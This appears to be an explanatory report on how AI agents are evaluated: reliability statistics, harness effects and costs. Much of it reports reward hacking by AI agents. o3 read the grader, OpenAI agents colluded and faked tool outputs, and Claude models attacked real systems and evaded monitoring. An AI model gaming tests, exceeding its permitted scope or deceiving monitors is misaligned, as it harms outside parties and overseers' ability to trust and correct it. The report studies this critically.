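Real tasks aren't equally difficult, so an average success rate isn't enough to work out how often an agent can repeat a task. These three imaginary agents all average 90%:

| Success rates on individual tasks | Average | Chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task |
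|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The last column is the average of *p*<sup>k</sup> over all tasks. It is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power *k*, and it is higher when the tasks differ in difficulty.

The third agent is much easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks it fails and do those by hand, whereas the first agent might fail at any task. But if the user picks eight tasks at random instead of repeating one, the chance that all eight succeed is 43% for every agent in the table.

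Attempts may also fail together. If a website is down for an afternoon, all eight attempts fail, even if the agent would normally succeed. Repeating a test on one day can therefore misrepresent how reliable the agent is over a month.

To measure reliability, researchers must run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, an unbiased estimate of its chance of *k* successes in a row is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the attempts. With four successes in five attempts, there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and both succeeded in six of them, so the estimate for two in a row is 60%. Squaring the measured 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates on average because the measured rate varies by chance.

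Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 τ-bench tasks, with equal numbers at each level of difficulty. Over five runs with simulated customers, the average success rate was 50%. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, about 3% would have succeeded all five times. In fact, 3 of the 18 did, or 17%. Because of how the tasks were chosen, this isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, but it shows how inaccurate it can be to predict repeated success from an average as if all tasks were equally difficult.

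An agent can have a stable total score and still be unreliable on individual tasks. Ouyang and colleagues reran all of GameWorld several times and found only limited variation in the overall results, which is useful for comparing models. But an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of the 170 tasks would also usually score within about 4 points of 50%, because lucky and unlucky attempts mostly cancel out. Its chance of completing any given task eight times in a row would be 0.4%.

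Some tests instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If an agent has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in all eight. The first number is relevant to a programmer who can test eight versions of a repair and keep one that works, but much less so when a single failure does harm, such as sending the wrong payment.

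### How much of a score belongs to the harness?

The clearest evidence of how much the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, where researchers changed the harness and kept the same model.

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly and found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

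OpenAI changed the system to keep the reasoning and to use compaction instead of deleting old material. With compaction, the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness on non-public games. The table gives the scores at four levels of reasoning effort and the total costs, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

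| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, harness with retained reasoning and compaction | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness with retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the harness shifted the score by 36 points at the highest reasoning setting and 80 points at the low one. The amount of reasoning seemed crucial in the standard harness but hardly mattered in the other.

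The rise from GPT-5.6's 7.8% in July to GPT-6's 99.95% in September also seems to be partly due to a change of harness. The first score came from the standard harness, and the second matches the results from the other one. GPT-6 Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, so the new model was far better, but by less than the list suggests.

A harness can also include help with a particular game. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on the public livestream Gemini Plays Pokémon. Zhang and colleagues report that it had tools for finding routes, a system for managing its memory, and hints about the game. The developer changed the harness several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions. In VideoGameBench, which allows none of this, the same model failed to reach the first checkpoint of the similar *Pokémon Crystal*.

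The comparison isn't exact, because the games differ and Zhang and colleagues stopped runs that made too little progress. But the claim that "Gemini finished Pokémon" clearly left out a lot of human work. Models have since needed less of it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* by July 2026 with a harness that gave it only the screen image.

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers switch the harness's perception, memory and reasoning modules on or off in six games. For example, if a model does much better when a program describes the screen for it, it probably had trouble with perception rather than planning.

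For web agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports results for each combination of model and harness. The SeeAct harness scored roughly 12 points higher on Online-Mind2Web with GPT-5 than Xue and colleagues had found with an older model, although the two tests used different graders. Browser Use's score rose much more on the same benchmark, but its harness, model and grader had all changed, so the two scores don't show how much each change contributed.

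### What a success costs

With GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, the better harness cost a third less to run, although better harnesses often cost more. ARC Prize found that it was also 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on games that both harnesses solved.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists costs for Online-Mind2Web that work out at $0.57 to $5.37 per attempt, though some may be too high. Users care more about the cost per completed task, which averages *c*/*p* if each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user can recognise failures and try again. No agent on the list completed more than 42.3% of the tasks, so at the listed prices the agent with the most expensive attempts cost at least $12.70 per completed task.

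Checking the results also costs money. Five minutes of a person's time per attempt may well cost more than running the model, and an agent that fails often needs more checks for each task it completes.

Testing people on ARC-AGI-3 was fairly cheap. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom harness called Tycho that scored 100% on the 25 public games in July 2026 for $2,986, or about $119 per game.

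### When is a strong harness fair?

Five weeks before GPT-6 came out, Tycho reached 100% by having a model build a working simulation of each game and test it against what had happened so far. Whether that result is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts settings that all of a company's customers can use and that developers didn't create for ARC-AGI-3. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he concedes that using different settings for each company's models may make comparisons less equal, but thinks this is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface, and a second harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

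This is a sensible compromise. Retained reasoning is part of the product OpenAI's customers use, so a test without it underestimates the performance they would get. A common harness may also suit one company's models better than another's, as the standard harness apparently did.

Help with a particular task is fair when the goal is to complete that task. Somebody who wants to finish *Pokémon* can reasonably give the model a route-finding tool, just as a company can give its agent a guide to its own software. But it is misleading to treat the result as evidence that the model could learn any game, because a person has already done some of the learning. Tycho falls between general and task-specific help, because its method is general but its developers could try it on the public games before submitting a score.

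Researchers can check how general a harness is by freezing it and running it on games or websites its developers haven't seen. If the harness still helps, it's reasonable to count it as part of the agent's ability. If developers have to add more hints and tools for every new game, the cost per task should include their time.

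## What changes when agents can recognise and exploit the test?

A harness that lets an agent read files and run code can help it do a task, but may also let it read the program that grades the task. The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners couldn't read its grading program. It tried many actions, repeated those that scored, and had no concept of a race. A language-model agent can read the instructions and the grading code, work out how to score without doing the task, and say, if asked, whether the user wanted that.

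An agent that can recognise and exploit the test may need only one attempt to find a shortcut that random play would never reach. But evaluators can question such an agent and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

### METR's findings in 2025

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how models from several developers cheated on METR's tests of software and AI research skills. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Instead, its program found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, which made the code appear almost infinitely fast.

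The models earned no reward for their scores on these tests. METR thinks they learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn rewards, and then did the same on tests that resembled their training.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the test. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR's main suggested explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder than those in HCAST and used a different harness.

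The true rates may be higher, because METR's detection methods missed cases. In a check on another model, a review of unusually high scores found three cases of cheating, and a language model that read the records found four. Only two cases appeared in both sets.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognise the plan as cheating when asked, but not that it considered the user's intention when it made the plan.

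Instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, whether the prompt told it to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR acknowledges that this scenario was contrived and that o3 may have recognised this.

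People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

### Shortcuts planted in text games

METR had to search long records for signs of cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made detection automatic by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used text versions of games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game. Depending on the game, the files contained one or more of four shortcuts:

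- the solution to the puzzle
- game code with a bug that the agent could exploit
- the opponent's private instructions
- a file that let the agent insert text into what the opponent saw

All the agent's actions passed through the researchers' software, which recorded when the agent used a shortcut.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. Each run was three games in a row, and they counted it as a hack if the agent used a shortcut in any of the three. The hack rate averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

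How often a model used one shortcut was a poor predictor of how often it used another. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 both exploited bugs in 28% of runs, but GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 2.9%. A benchmark with only one kind of shortcut could therefore make two models look equally trustworthy when they aren't.

In further experiments with five models, most hacked more as the games got harder. Forbidding hacks reduced them but did not stop them. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, although the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when told this. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again.

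Roth and colleagues see this repetition as a sign that the hacks were deliberate. It makes accidents unlikely, but a model that thought it was allowed to use the file would also open it again, and the standard Wordle instructions didn't mention the other files. Some uses of the planted bugs may also have been accidental. In Tower of Hanoi, the bug let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player might do without noticing the bug.

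### Shortcuts planted in data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put shortcuts in the data instead. Agents had to build statistical models that predicted one column of a table from the others. They could check their predictions on a public test set as often as they liked, while the researchers kept another set hidden to test whether the models worked on new data.

In one task, each row came from an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict was

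*y* = β<sup>⊤</sup>*x* + *b*<sub>e</sub> + noise

where *x* is the row's 50 measurements, β gives the weight of each one, and *b*<sub>e</sub> is an offset specific to that entity. If a device always reads 5 units higher than its measurements suggest, an agent can learn this from the training data. That improves its predictions for the same device in the public test, but the hidden set contains only new devices, so the agent's advantage disappears.

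In another task, the training data contained near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent should have reported that there was nothing to learn.

The researchers ran seven agents about 180 times each and had two language models judge the results. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels.

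Half the runs included an extra rule warning against shortcuts such as duplicates and shared entities. The table shows the percentage of runs with reward hacking.

| Agent | Basic instructions | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
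| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The average fell by only 6.2 percentage points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because the model recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded any, its rate was 46.8%.

Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they recorded it. The hacking rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. In an earlier trial on a different task, an instruction to log experiments had seemed to stop cheating altogether, but that trial had only three runs per condition.

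Not all of this was cheating in the ordinary sense. The basic instructions told agents to get the lowest error and didn't say that the model had to work for new entities. A company forecasting for its existing customers would want the model to use each customer's history. The judges also had to count any solution that did much worse on the hidden data, even if the agent reached it by ordinary optimisation. The 54.0% average with the extra rule is therefore better evidence that agents disregard what users want.

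Agents often noticed the shortcuts. In runs that both judges classified as hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of them at least 88% of the time. But agents that noticed a shortcut didn't always question whether it was legitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%.

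### The OpenAI incident

These planted shortcuts could not hurt anyone outside the experiment. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days at OpenAI and records from about 1,300 agents.

The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

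OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, used the repository as a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over five days.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flags, and they could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a stricter grader than the one they faced.

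About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and about 60 joined mainly for that reason. About 30 joined mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

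At least 96 records contained faked outputs from the agents' tools. All of those METR found were small tests of a technique for fooling the grader, and the agents rarely discussed hiding anything from people.

METR's account has important limits. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and could not rule out that the model had misled it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI's terms for the investigation also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

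### Does cheating spread?

Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This doesn't prove that they copied one another, because they ran on similar models, many had impossible tasks, and they had come to the board looking for help.

The faked tool outputs are clearer evidence of copying. METR found that after one agent posted its technique on the board, several others reproduced it and some extended it. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had faked an output. At least three agents seem to have independently found a way to fake outputs earlier, but few others adopted their methods.

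Tests of single agents can underestimate cheating in a group whose members can communicate. If each of 250 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way to cheat, there is a 92% chance that at least one will find a way and be able to share it with the others.

### The Claude incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It added a fourth case in a longer assessment in September.

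Each model had to retrieve a flag from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the test environment had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed.

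In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided it had trusted those statements too much. It had rerun the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the changes made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

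Anthropic also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the original model had engaged in what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also found that the model had been reckless, meaning willing to cause harm to finish the task.

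Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it was attacking real systems, but carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the software accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

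The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

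### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters because a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Let *q* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *m*<sub>T</sub> its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *m*<sub>R</sub> its rate in the others. The overall rate is

*qm*<sub>T</sub> + (1 − *q*)*m*<sub>R</sub>

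Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 2%. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 18%.

The test can also overstate the attack rate. A model might attack a system 30% of the time when it thinks the system is simulated, but only 1% of the time when it thinks it is real. With the same levels of suspicion, the attack rate would be 29% in the test and about 4% in real use. Making the test more realistic helps only if the model finds it convincing.

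AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that the model was certain, or that the suspicion changed its behaviour.

Evaluators could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave about 40 runs out of 1,000. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Those runs might also be unusual in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

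Anthropic has looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it suspected a test even when it didn't write this down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, a judge linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

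Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against excusing harmful behaviour because the model says it thought nobody was real. In simulated versions of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

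### Misalignment, literal-mindedness or bad tests?

Poor test design contributed to the incidents. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared repository, and Anthropic's models had an internet connection even though their instructions said they didn't. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation also suggests clearer instructions would have helped.

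But test design can't explain why models behave differently in the same test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Another explanation is that the models pursued their tasks too literally. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise. The BaitBench agents achieved low error, as instructed, and the text-game agents hacked more when winning honestly was harder. On this view, the models resemble the CoastRunners agent but have far better tools.

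Some of the OpenAI agents don't fit this explanation. They risked failing their own tasks, for instance by trying to crash their own target programs, so that other agents could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. But many of these agents had already concluded that they couldn't pass, so the risk to their own scores was small. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain their willingness to help.

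The case for misalignment rests on the models disregarding limits they understood. OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, and o3 planned to cheat after METR had told it not to. A model is misaligned in this sense if it puts finishing the task, or appearing to finish it, above such limits, even if it has no secret long-term goal. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 and called the behaviour a more severe form of problems it had already seen, rather than a new kind of misalignment.

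METR warned in 2025 that training models not to cheat, by penalising the cheating that monitors catch, could teach them to cheat in ways that monitors miss. At the time, o3 described its shortcuts openly. In a later METR test, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so the newer models may really have improved. But they may also have been better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree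 about which explanation is right.
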